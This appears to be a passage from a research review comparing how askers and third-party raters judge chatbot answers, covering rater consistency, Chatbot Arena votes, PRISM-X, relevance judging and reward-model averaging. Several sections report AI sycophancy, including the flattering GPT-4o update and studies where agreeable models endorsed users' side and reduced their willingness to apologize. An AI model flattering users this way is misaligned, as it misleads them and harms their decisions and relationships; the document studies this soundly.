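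In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100, which is a third-party judgment by a criterion. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, the same rater's scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in other technical language. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

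That figure is not evidence of how people judge their own conversations. Even for harm ratings, it is unclear which set of labels is better. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness. The scale may explain part of the gap, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

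### Standards that rise over time

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Each vote compared two models whose versions were fixed, so any change in the verdicts on a given pair has to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

For the same two models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

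Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q₁ and q₂ and has a threshold r for what is acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" if even the better answer falls below r, and otherwise picks the better one. If q₁ is 6, q₂ is 5 and r is 4, the voter picks the first answer. If r rises to 7, the voter rejects both, although the first is still better.

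The share grew by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, so a changing crowd doesn't account for the rise. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty barely changed the result, but the log contains no text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical prompts. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share. They can't tell from the votes whether people wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its flaws.

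Over the same months the models on the site improved: one from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Visitors still rejected both answers about as often as before, 20.6% of the time against 19.4%. A first-person verdict that an answer is acceptable therefore depends on when the person gave it, while a preference between two answers seems to keep its meaning for longer.

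Developers who need the first kind of verdict can partly correct for the drift. For each model, Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to estimate each month's change, then subtracted that change from the model's results. This cut the average rise for eighteen models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Rankings, ratings and behavior in PRISM-X

The format of the question matters even within a single sitting. In September 2025, two years after the original PRISM study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited its participants back for *PRISM-X* (2026). The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was a copy of it trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third was another copy trained on the same ratings, with an extra set of learned numbers for each participant so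 that it could adapt to that person. The fourth was a Llama model given a written description of the participant, based on demographic facts alone or on those facts and a summary of their earlier conversations and ratings.

Each participant had four rounds of conversation. Three followed PRISM's original instructions, and one concerned the participant's emotional wellbeing. In each round, all four models first answered a single prompt, and the participant picked a favorite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription, up to $10, though no money changed hands.

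The table shows the results, with ratings and prices relative to the ordinary model.

| Model | Chosen as favorite after the first answer | Rating after the conversation | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, adapted to the participant | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

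People preferred models trained on ratings that they and others had given two years earlier, including in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the original study hadn't covered. Adapting the model to the individual added little. This is good evidence that first-person ratings reflect lasting preferences, at least at the level of a whole population.

Individual verdicts were less consistent. To measure self-consistency, Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had given in the same round. The favorite was the same 68.8% of the time. With four models, chance would give 25%, so this is a better result than the 68% for choices between two answers, where chance would give 50%.

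They also compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones −1, and random ones 0 on average. The mean was 0.57, which corresponds to agreement on a little under five of the six pairs. People therefore contradicted themselves within minutes, on about one pair per round, when judging conversations they had just had. Some of this is probably carelessness, and some may come from participants having to order models they found about equally good.

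Ratings and prices gave the same favorite 72.3% of the time. The model participants wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and the model they wrote to most, matched their stated favorite in only about 30% to 39% of cases. The stated preferences may still be accurate, since people may write first to the model whose answer puzzled them, or write more to one that keeps misunderstanding. But a company that treats long conversations as a sign of approval isn't measuring what its users would report.

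Participants' general views about AI hardly changed. When shown the description of a good AI system they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is a weaker test than asking them to write a new description, because it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words. Even so, people can have stable views about how a chatbot should behave and still waver over which of four chatbots behaved best.

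### What people rewarded

In the opening round, each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favorite by 1.57. The two models trained on ratings wrote longer answers than the ordinary one, and the model with the written description wrote the shortest. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the adapted model kept some of its advantage, but the other trained model's advantage shrank considerably. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so favoring them isn't necessarily an error.

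The researchers then had another language model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The models trained on ratings scored higher than the other two on specificity (by 0.46 points), sycophancy (0.50) and relationship-seeking (0.63), which means acting like a friend rather than a tool. With length held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

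Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that the extra specificity is worth about two rating points, the extra sycophancy about one, and the extra friendliness less than one. Most of what people liked about the trained models was therefore not sycophancy. These are only associations, because the experiment didn't vary the traits one at a time. But they fit a plausible loop in which people approve of agreement, training makes the model more agreeable, and people approve again. The experiment included no model trained on strangers' judgments of the same answers, so it can't show that first-person ratings produce more sycophancy than third-party ones.

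OpenAI had a similar experience with far more users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

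Before the release, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The testers hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks. Still, people's approval of their own conversations didn't reveal the problems with a model that OpenAI soon judged unfit to keep.

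### Judging advice about oneself

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether she was right to tell her brother that his speech was too long. One answer is that she was only being honest. Another is that he may have felt humiliated and that she could apologize. Ruth knows much more about the quarrel than a stranger does, but she also has a stake in being right, so she may prefer the first answer even if the second would help her more.

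Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied this situation with 800 people. Each participant recalled a real conflict similar to one of four common kinds, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They then discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, chosen at random. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

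Those who talked to the agreeable version ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In the final version of the study, published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues added an experiment in which participants imagined themselves in a conflict that someone had described on Reddit. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had, and the agreeable advice swayed both groups equally.

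The researchers acknowledge that the comparison lacked a neutral version. Some of the difference could therefore come from the critical model, which was instructed to disapprove of whatever the participant had done. The researchers also didn't establish who had been at fault in the live conversations, so some participants may have been correct to feel more in the right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) helps with the missing baseline. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or had no AI to talk to. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic model reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions and shifted more toward the AI for advice, but they didn't spend significantly less time with others.

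People asking for an outside view have trouble noticing this kind of flattery because they would need that view to notice it. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable model mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, so participants had less to check their own account against. Many participants described the agreeable model as "objective" or "fair", and such descriptions were about as common for the critical model.

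A stranger also gets only the asker's side of the story, but has no stake in it. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the community had decided from the writer's account alone that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven language models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. The community's verdicts reflect its own norms, though, and people elsewhere might judge some of the conflicts differently.

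People who ask factual questions often don't know the answer. If one reply says two medicines are safe to take together and another says they aren't, an asker who doesn't check has to go by how clear, detailed and confident each reply sounds. Their choice then shows only which reply convinced them.

### A short-sighted preference is still a preference

People may still prefer the flattering answer. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) gives the example of someone who enjoys smoking while despising the habit and worrying about their health. That person really does want the cigarette. In the same way, if Ruth reads both answers about her brother and picks the one that takes her side, she prefers that answer, even if it leads her not to make an apology she would later be glad to have made. A developer may report that users preferred the agreeable model, but can't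 infer from this that the model was good for them.

The findings on sycophancy cast more doubt on whether people's ratings of their own conversations show what benefits them than on whether they show what people prefer. The findings on stability cast doubt on preference too, because a participant who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 hasn't revealed any preference, even a short-sighted one.

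The smoker knows what a cigarette is, but many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought they were getting an honest assessment. If they wanted honest advice and chose the agreeable answer because they thought it was honest, they were mistaken about the answer, and their choice might not match what Hausman calls their total evaluation, which takes in everything they consider relevant. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may shift once they can see the sycophancy. The researchers told participants about the models' instructions only after collecting the ratings. Asking for a second rating at that point would help distinguish people who like flattery from people who hadn't recognized it.

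A developer can measure benefit and still leave the judgment to the user. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* lists outcomes that appear days or weeks after a conversation, such as less regret, progress toward a person's goals and better relationships. A developer could ask Ruth a month later whether she was glad she had followed the advice. Her answer would still be first-person, and by then she would know how things had turned out with her brother. But if the chatbot had persuaded her that the quarrel was entirely his fault, she might not regret the advice.

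## How often third parties agree with the person who asked

The rate at which third parties agree with the person who asked means little on its own. If Ruth asks for a draft and picks A, and a stranger picks B, the stranger may have misjudged what she needed, or Ruth may have clicked in a hurry and might have picked B on another day. Researchers have to compare the agreement rate with the rate that chance would produce, with how often two strangers agree, and with how often askers repeat their own choices.

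### Experts who judged users' answers again

Chatbot Arena allows a direct test, because its visitors vote on answers to their own prompts and other people can judge the same answers later. Chiang and colleagues drew a random sample of 160 battles (the site's term for contests between two models) in which OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo had faced a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, whom the researchers call experts, then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They had instructions to check facts carefully, for instance with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

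The experts agreed with the users 72.8% to 83.1% of the time, and with each other 79.4% to 89.8%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles, so two people could often agree just because both tended to favor it. Against Llama 2, users picked it 81.2% of the time and one expert picked it 89.4%. If each had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 of the battles, or about 75%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for every comparison. It is approximate because it ignores ties.

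| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Agreement expected from the win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

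In the battles against Llama 2, users agreed with the experts about as often as expected by chance given the win rates, while the experts agreed with each other considerably more often. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, by contrast, one expert agreed with the users more often than with the other expert, but that four-point difference could easily be chance in a sample this small.

Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between the two kinds of agreement to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They attributed disagreement between experts mostly to prompts with no single right answer, where a person could reasonably favor either reply.

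The same could be true of the users. Suppose Ruth had entered her request in Chatbot Arena and voted for the funny draft. The experts, two graduate students with a search engine, would have found almost nothing to check, and both might have chosen the warm draft. That would have lowered the users' agreement with the experts and raised the experts' agreement with each other, just as if Ruth had made a mistake.

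Both explanations probably hold for some votes. To learn how many, researchers would have to question users right after they vote, since the site doesn't ask anyone to register. They could show each user what the expert's fact-check found and offer a chance to change the vote. Users would switch if they had overlooked an important error, but not if they wanted that answer anyway. Researchers could also ask users what the answer was for, tell the expert, and see whether the expert switched. Showing some pairs twice would reveal how many votes were slips.

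An easier check would be to sort the disagreements in the existing votes by whether the answer the user chose contains a factual error. The disagreements should cluster on factual prompts where an expert can name the error if most come from users' mistakes, and on prompts like Ruth's if most come from users knowing something the experts don't.

Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *VisionArena*, using questions about images from the same site. Three experts, all PhD students, labeled 100 battles according to their own preferences. With ties excluded, users and experts agreed 72% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. The researchers sampled battles from every pair of models, so a shared preference for one strong model explains less of this agreement.

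An expert was thus almost as likely to agree with the person who had asked as with another expert. This suggests that most of the disagreement was the kind that arises between any two people, and that only a little arose because one of them was the asker. The experts and users also scored the models similarly overall. Scores based on 516 expert labels had a correlation of 0.88 with scores based on users' votes, and 0.87 when only the order of the models counted.

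### People who use a model and people who read its output

The gap can be wider when users do more with a model than read one reply. Lee and colleagues built HALIE partly to find such cases. The framework classifies evaluations by target (the finished output or the whole process of producing it, including the user's queries and edits), perspective (first-person or third-party), and criterion (quality or preference). Tests of language models had mostly used only one of the eight possible combinations, in which a third party judges the quality of the output.

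Lee and colleagues tried the framework on five tasks with four now long outdated models: three versions of GPT-3 and a competitor, Jumbo. In the summarization task, 39 crowdworkers each corrected a model's one-sentence summaries of ten articles, then rated how helpful the model had been. Another 18 workers, who hadn't edited any summaries, rated the models' original summaries of 100 articles.

| Model | Helpfulness, rated by users (out of 5) | Size of users' edits (words) | Summaries consistent with the article, according to outsiders | Relevance, rated by outsiders (out of 5) |
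|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 4.20 | 12.4 | 65% | 4.07 |
| TextBabbage | 3.40 | 16.3 | 89% | 4.15 |
| Davinci | 3.80 | 14.2 | 57% | 3.70 |
| Jumbo | 3.30 | 15.1 | 56% | 3.80 |

Users found TextDavinci the most helpful and edited its summaries the least. Third parties also rated its summaries the most coherent, but they judged those of TextBabbage, a much smaller model, far more consistent with the articles and slightly more relevant. The passages TextBabbage copied from the articles averaged about 16 words, compared with about 4 for TextDavinci. A copied sentence seldom contradicts its source, but it can be a poor starting point for someone who has to edit it into a summary. The system fed users' edits back to the model as examples. As the session went on, users had to edit TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's more, which third parties couldn't notice because they read single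 summaries.

However, the users were rating a tool, while the outsiders were rating properties of a text. If Lee and colleagues had asked the outsiders which summary would need the least editing, they might have agreed with the users. The result shows that a common third-party test can rank a different model first from the one users find most helpful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of being the user.

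In the crossword task, 350 people spent half an hour on a puzzle with a model they could consult, and the researchers could compare users' opinions with the puzzle's solution. Users rated TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but they got significantly more letters right with it on only one. On another, people did worse with TextDavinci and TextBabbage than with the other two models. Across all the puzzles, TextBabbage had the second-highest helpfulness rating, but its users got only 47% of the letters right, compared with 55% and 56% for users of the two lower-rated models.

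Lee and colleagues suspect that people found fluent, confident answers helpful even when they were false. For example, when a user asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered the United States. This supports Chiang and colleagues' explanation of the disagreements on Chatbot Arena, at least for questions with right answers. In a metaphor-writing task, which had no right answers, people who wrote with a model's help were most satisfied with TextDavinci, while outsiders rated sentences written with Davinci highest, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

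Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, avoided the problem of different questions by having both groups rate the same conversations on the same scales. They started with 1,920 dialogues between crowdworkers and four chatbots designed to show empathy. After each dialogue, the crowdworker had rated the chatbot on qualities such as politeness, empathy and likability, and graded the dialogue overall. Three other workers then read each dialogue and gave their own ratings.

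The readers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall grade. The correlation between readers' and participants' scores was 0.32 for individual dialogues and 0.97 for the chatbots' average scores.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because, with only four chatbots, one that is clearly better or worse than the rest can produce a high correlation almost by itself. The correlation between the chatbots' rankings was only 0.61, which wasn't statistically significant. The participants' ratings also depended on whether the conversation was about a positive or a negative emotion. The readers' ratings showed no such effect and could reliably distinguish only one chatbot from the others.

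Some of the readers may have been careless, since the researchers rejected a quarter of the completed assignments. GPT-4 read the same dialogues with detailed instructions, and its scores correlated with the participants' at 0.58. The dialogues therefore contained more information about the participants' verdicts than the human readers used.

In Svikhnushina and Pu's dialogues, though, the participants were each given an emotion and a situation to act out. They knew what it was like to talk to the chatbot, but they weren't discussing troubles of their own. The gap between participants and readers therefore probably doesn't come from private facts like those about Ruth's father. It could be larger with people who had real problems.

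### Judges who know something about the person

Third parties might agree more often with the person who asked if they knew more about that person. Malaviya and colleagues couldn't test this because the people asking in their study were invented.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared real participants with simulated strangers. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and description of a good AI system. They then had it play that person and rank the models based on the four conversations the participant had held in one round. These conversations included everything the participant had typed, including any complaints.

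Over 1,855 rounds, GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's rankings and the participants' averaged 0.22, meaning they put about 61% of the pairs of models in the same order. The tau between participants' own ratings and rankings was much higher, at 0.57. But when Kirk and colleagues combined each set of rankings into an overall score for each model, the scores from GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the participants' rankings.

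A judge can get such totals right without being able to predict individual choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A to model B. A program that ignores the conversations and picks A at random 60% of the time will match people's choices only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), yet its totals will be almost exactly right. The evidence that GPT-4o could predict individual preferences to some extent is therefore its tau of 0.22 rather than its correlation of 0.99.

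The correlation also covers only four models, and GPT-4o swapped the top two, though participants only slightly preferred one to the other. In another version of the experiment, GPT-4o held its own conversations in the role of each participant before ranking the models. Its rankings then matched those of individual participants less well, with a tau of 0.11, but it got the overall order of the four models right.

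In *Standing in Your Shoes* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021), 16 users each rated and reviewed 15 films they had seen, then rated more films suggested by six recommendation programs. For each user, three strangers from a group of 19 assessors read the user's ratings and reviews and guessed how the user would rate the new films.

After reading 15 reviews by a user, the assessors predicted the user's exact rating of a film on a five-point scale 32.9% of the time. They correctly predicted whether the user liked the film 62.1% of the time, and agreed with one another 67.8% of the time. This was only moderately better than random guessing, which would have been right about half the time because users liked about half the films. The assessors found dislikes harder to predict than likes and tended to predict ratings that were too high.

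Other researchers have tested whether readers can tell what a writer felt. This task differs from choosing between answers, but both require readers to infer something about a person that the text may not state. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked each post as neutral or as expressing one or more of 27 emotions. Six readers then did the same for each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer in at least two of these.

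Li and colleagues scored the readers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when readers miss an emotion the author marked or add one the author didn't. Readers who resembled the author scored 0.32, only slightly higher than other readers, who scored 0.28. A group of five language models scored 0.40. Readers did well on posts with explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you", but badly on less explicit ones, such as a post that only introduced a pet dove named Toki. The dove's owner had marked that post as expressing love, excitement and optimism.

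The labels people gave their own posts weren't always convincing either. Some people marked their posts as neutral despite obvious signs of emotion, and the researchers couldn't check what those people had felt.

*Understanding Annotator Perception* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) found a similar gap with 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases. Readers were moderately good at judging what the writers intended to do next, such as buying from the same company again, with a correlation of 0.47. They were worst at judging how far the writers attributed what had happened to outside circumstances.

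### Random errors and shared errors

Strangers in these studies often misjudge individuals but still rank models or programs in roughly the right order. Whether they get the order right depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

Suppose 1,000 people each send a prompt to models A and B, and 600 of them prefer A's answer. A rater then judges all 1,000 pairs and agrees with the asker 75% of the time. If the rater's errors are random, and so equally likely whichever answer the asker preferred, the rater picks A for 450 of the 600 people who preferred it and for 100 of the 400 who preferred B. Model A still wins, by 550 to 450, although the rater misjudged the preferences of 250 people.

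Random errors shrink A's lead to 2m − 1 times its real size, where m is how often the rater's choice matches the asker's, just as inattention shrinks a lead in Cai and Li's formula. When m is 0.75, the rater's results show half of A's real lead. A smaller lead takes more data to detect. With 1,000 prompts, chance typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points, so an A with an expected share of 55% would almost certainly still come out ahead. With 100 prompts, chance typically moves the result by about five points, and B would come out ahead about one time in seven.

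Now suppose another rater also matches 75% of the askers but mistakes length for quality, and B writes longer answers. All 250 of this rater's errors involve people who preferred A, so A loses 350 to 650.

| Who is choosing | Picks for A | Picks for B | Match with askers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The askers | 600 | 400 | – |
| A rater whose errors are random | 550 | 450 | 75% |
| A rater whose errors all favor B | 350 | 650 | 75% |

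Both raters agree with the askers at the same rate, so that rate can't show which of them has the ranking wrong. Collecting more prompts won't correct the biased rater's result. Several raters with the same bias might even agree with one another more often than careful raters do, which would make their labels look more reliable.

Raters can also make the same mistake about one person without favoring either model overall. For example, every stranger may wrongly choose the warm speech for Ruth. If model A wrote that speech and model B wrote the answer that strangers wrongly choose for the next person, the two mistakes cancel out in the ranking of the models, but Ruth would still get the wrong speech.

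The film study shows this pattern. A majority of three assessors should be right about 68% of the time if each is right 62.1% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority was actually right 64.4% of the time, so the assessors seem to have often been wrong about the same films. Their guesses still put the six recommendation programs in the same order as the users' real ratings did. When Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on random resamples of the data, tau between the two orderings averaged between 0.63 and 0.87, depending on how they scored the programs. The usual method, which tests programs on films the user had already rated, matched the users' ratings of the new films less well, with a tau of between 0.20 and 0.50.

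The battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 seem to involve both kinds of disagreement. Users picked GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and experts about 88%, yet they disagreed on about a quarter of the battles. Ignoring ties, this means that only the expert picked GPT-4-Turbo in roughly 16% of battles, and only the user did in roughly 9%. Most of these disagreements canceled out, and the rest made GPT-4-Turbo's lead smaller among users than among experts, though still large. Random mistakes by users could explain the smaller lead, since they pull a lopsided result toward 50%. But a minority of users with good reasons to prefer Llama 2's answer could also explain it, so the win rates don't show which explanation is right.

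Researchers who test search engines have dealt with this problem for decades, because they rely on judges to mark which documents are relevant to a request. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three groups of judges: experts who had written the requests, experts who hadn't, and non-experts who hadn't. The groups agreed poorly about which documents were relevant. Changing the group had only a small effect on the search systems' scores and ranks, but the effect was consistent, which random errors wouldn't produce. Bailey and colleagues concluded that non-experts who hadn't written the requests may not be an adequate substitute for the people who had.

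*Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* describes a search competition based on requests that people had emailed to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. No CSIRO staff were available to judge the documents that year, so the competitors did it. To bring their judgments closer to those of insiders, the organizers gave them the asker's original email and the final reply. The reply showed how someone who knew the subject had understood the request, and developers who work from logged prompts usually have nothing like it.

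More recent work suggests that disagreement among judges matters more as systems improve. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two new judges per topic re-judged a test collection from 2019. Again, the judges agreed poorly but the ranking of the search systems stayed stable. However, when the researchers scored the human judges as if they were search systems, the best systems did about as well as the humans. The researchers put the highest meaningful score at about 0.81 out of 1, because people disagree about what is relevant. A system that scores higher may only have learned the preferences of the judges who made the official labels.

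Language models that are close in quality presumably pose the same problem. If 60% of askers prefer model A, raters' errors have to favor B quite heavily to reverse the result, but if only 52% prefer A, errors that favor B on a net 3% of prompts are enough.

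## What the reward model learns from each design

If raters tend to misjudge askers in the same direction, an evaluation can rank the wrong model first. In training, the same misjudgment rewards the wrong kind of answer. The developer may not notice, because a reward model fits third-party judgments as well as it fits first-person ones.

### Two averages

Take one prompt, q, and two answers, A and B. Many people send this prompt, and θ again stands for whatever a particular asker wants. Let c(θ) be how often askers who want θ choose A. If askers judge the answers themselves, the share of comparisons that A wins is

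p(first-person) = Σ P(θ | q) × c(θ)

where P(θ | q) is the share of those askers who want θ.

If strangers judge, A's share depends on who the strangers are and whom they picture. Let w(r) be the share of judgments that come from rater r. Let I(θ | q, r) be how often that rater imagines an asker who wants θ, and g(θ, r) how often they pick A for such an asker. Then

p(third-party) = Σ w(r) × [ Σ I(θ | q, r) × g(θ, r) ]

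The outer sum runs over the raters, and the inner sum runs over the askers each rater imagines. For raters who report their own taste, the inner sum becomes how often they themselves prefer A. The two shares are equal if raters imagine askers in the right proportions and guess their choices correctly, or if their errors happen to cancel.

Training then looks for scores whose difference, put through the logistic function, gives the observed share. Solved for the scores, this is

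score of A − score of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Response A's lead in reward score over the other response depends only on p, the share of comparisons A wins. If A wins 66% of them, its lead is the same whether the judges were the people who asked the questions or third parties, so nobody can tell from the scores which group's average preference the model learned.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model. The asker's purpose and the rater's picture of the asker are both hidden context. They prove that when a prompt has many possible answers, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, which is how often an answer would beat another one picked at random, averaged over the hidden context. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that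 can give every answer any score. In practice, most prompts appear only once in the training data, so reward models also average over similar prompts.

### An invented medical question

Suppose people ask a chatbot, "What does a high potassium result mean?" All the numbers here are invented. Patients with a test result send 80% of these prompts, and students send the other 20%. The short answer explains what to do next, and the long one explains how kidneys regulate potassium. Patients choose the short answer with probability 0.8, students with probability 0.1. Askers as a whole therefore choose it with probability

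0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

The score difference is ln(0.66 / 0.34), or about +0.66 in favor of the short answer. (The two figures match by coincidence.)

Now strangers judge the same answers. They know exactly how patients and students choose, but the prompt sounds to them like an exam question, and they imagine a student 60% of the time. They choose the short answer with probability

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

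The score difference is now about −0.49, so training favors the long answer, which most askers don't want. The raters' only mistake was about who was asking, but it had to be large to reverse the result. The short answer would still have scored higher if they had imagined a patient more than about 57% of the time.

Later steps can enlarge the error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of training a language model on a reward model's scores. In that result, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e raised to the power β × (score difference), where a larger β lets the model move further from its starting point. The table assumes that the model starts out giving each answer half the time.

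| Who made the comparisons | Short answer chosen | Score difference | Short answers after training, β = 1 | Short answers after training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askers | 66% | +0.66 | 66% | 96% |
| Raters who imagine a student 60% of the time | 38% | −0.49 | 38% | 8% |

Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers take a majority vote among several raters before training. If five of these raters judge independently, the majority picks the short answer 28% of the time, and the score difference widens to −0.93.

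Raters with accurate beliefs can also distort the scores. If every rater knew that 80% of askers were patients and picked the answer most askers would choose, the short answer would win every comparison. No finite score difference fits a 100% win rate, so training would keep pushing the scores apart until some other limit stopped it. The short answer would correctly score higher, but the data would no longer show that students want a different answer.

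### Who sends which prompts

A reward model could serve both patients and students if it could distinguish them by their wording. Patients might write "my result", for example, while students might ask for "the mechanism". In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues remark that the prompts people write loosely divide up their preferences, so a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn to answer different kinds of prompts differently without knowing who is asking. This may help explain why adapting the model to each participant added only 1.46 rating points out of 100 over pooled training, although a weak method of adaptation would also produce a small gain. A model can also learn such patterns from third-party comparisons, but they then depend on whom raters associate with a given wording.

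The original PRISM study offers some evidence of how much a prompt reveals about its author. Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening prompts by topic, and 70% fell into 22 topics. For each topic, they estimated how a participant's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of raising it, after allowing for the type of conversation. Of these effects, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than participants from any other region did.

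But people from different backgrounds also asked the same things. Among small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Participants' ratings still differed when the prompt was effectively the same.

Most of the mixture therefore remains even when the reward model has the prompt as input, at least for demographic traits. In ordinary use, a prompt may reveal more about its author's purpose than about their age or religion. The PRISM instructions also steered people toward values and controversy, which probably led different kinds of people to ask the same questions.

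Learning from who sends which prompts also risks confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that niche questions call for jargon, when the experts' training explains both their questions and their preference. A layperson who asks a niche question would then get an answer written for a doctor.

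Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the problem with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using a version to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels so that every pair had a verdict under both criteria. Each simulated person cared about one criterion, and the researchers gave the reward models this information. They varied how often people wrote the matching type of prompt, from half the time (no link) to always. When people always wrote matching prompts, the models did well on those prompts, but their accuracy on mismatched ones fell to just below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved when the training data contained more mismatched examples. This is an extreme case, because the two criteria often conflict and real people rarely divide so neatly.

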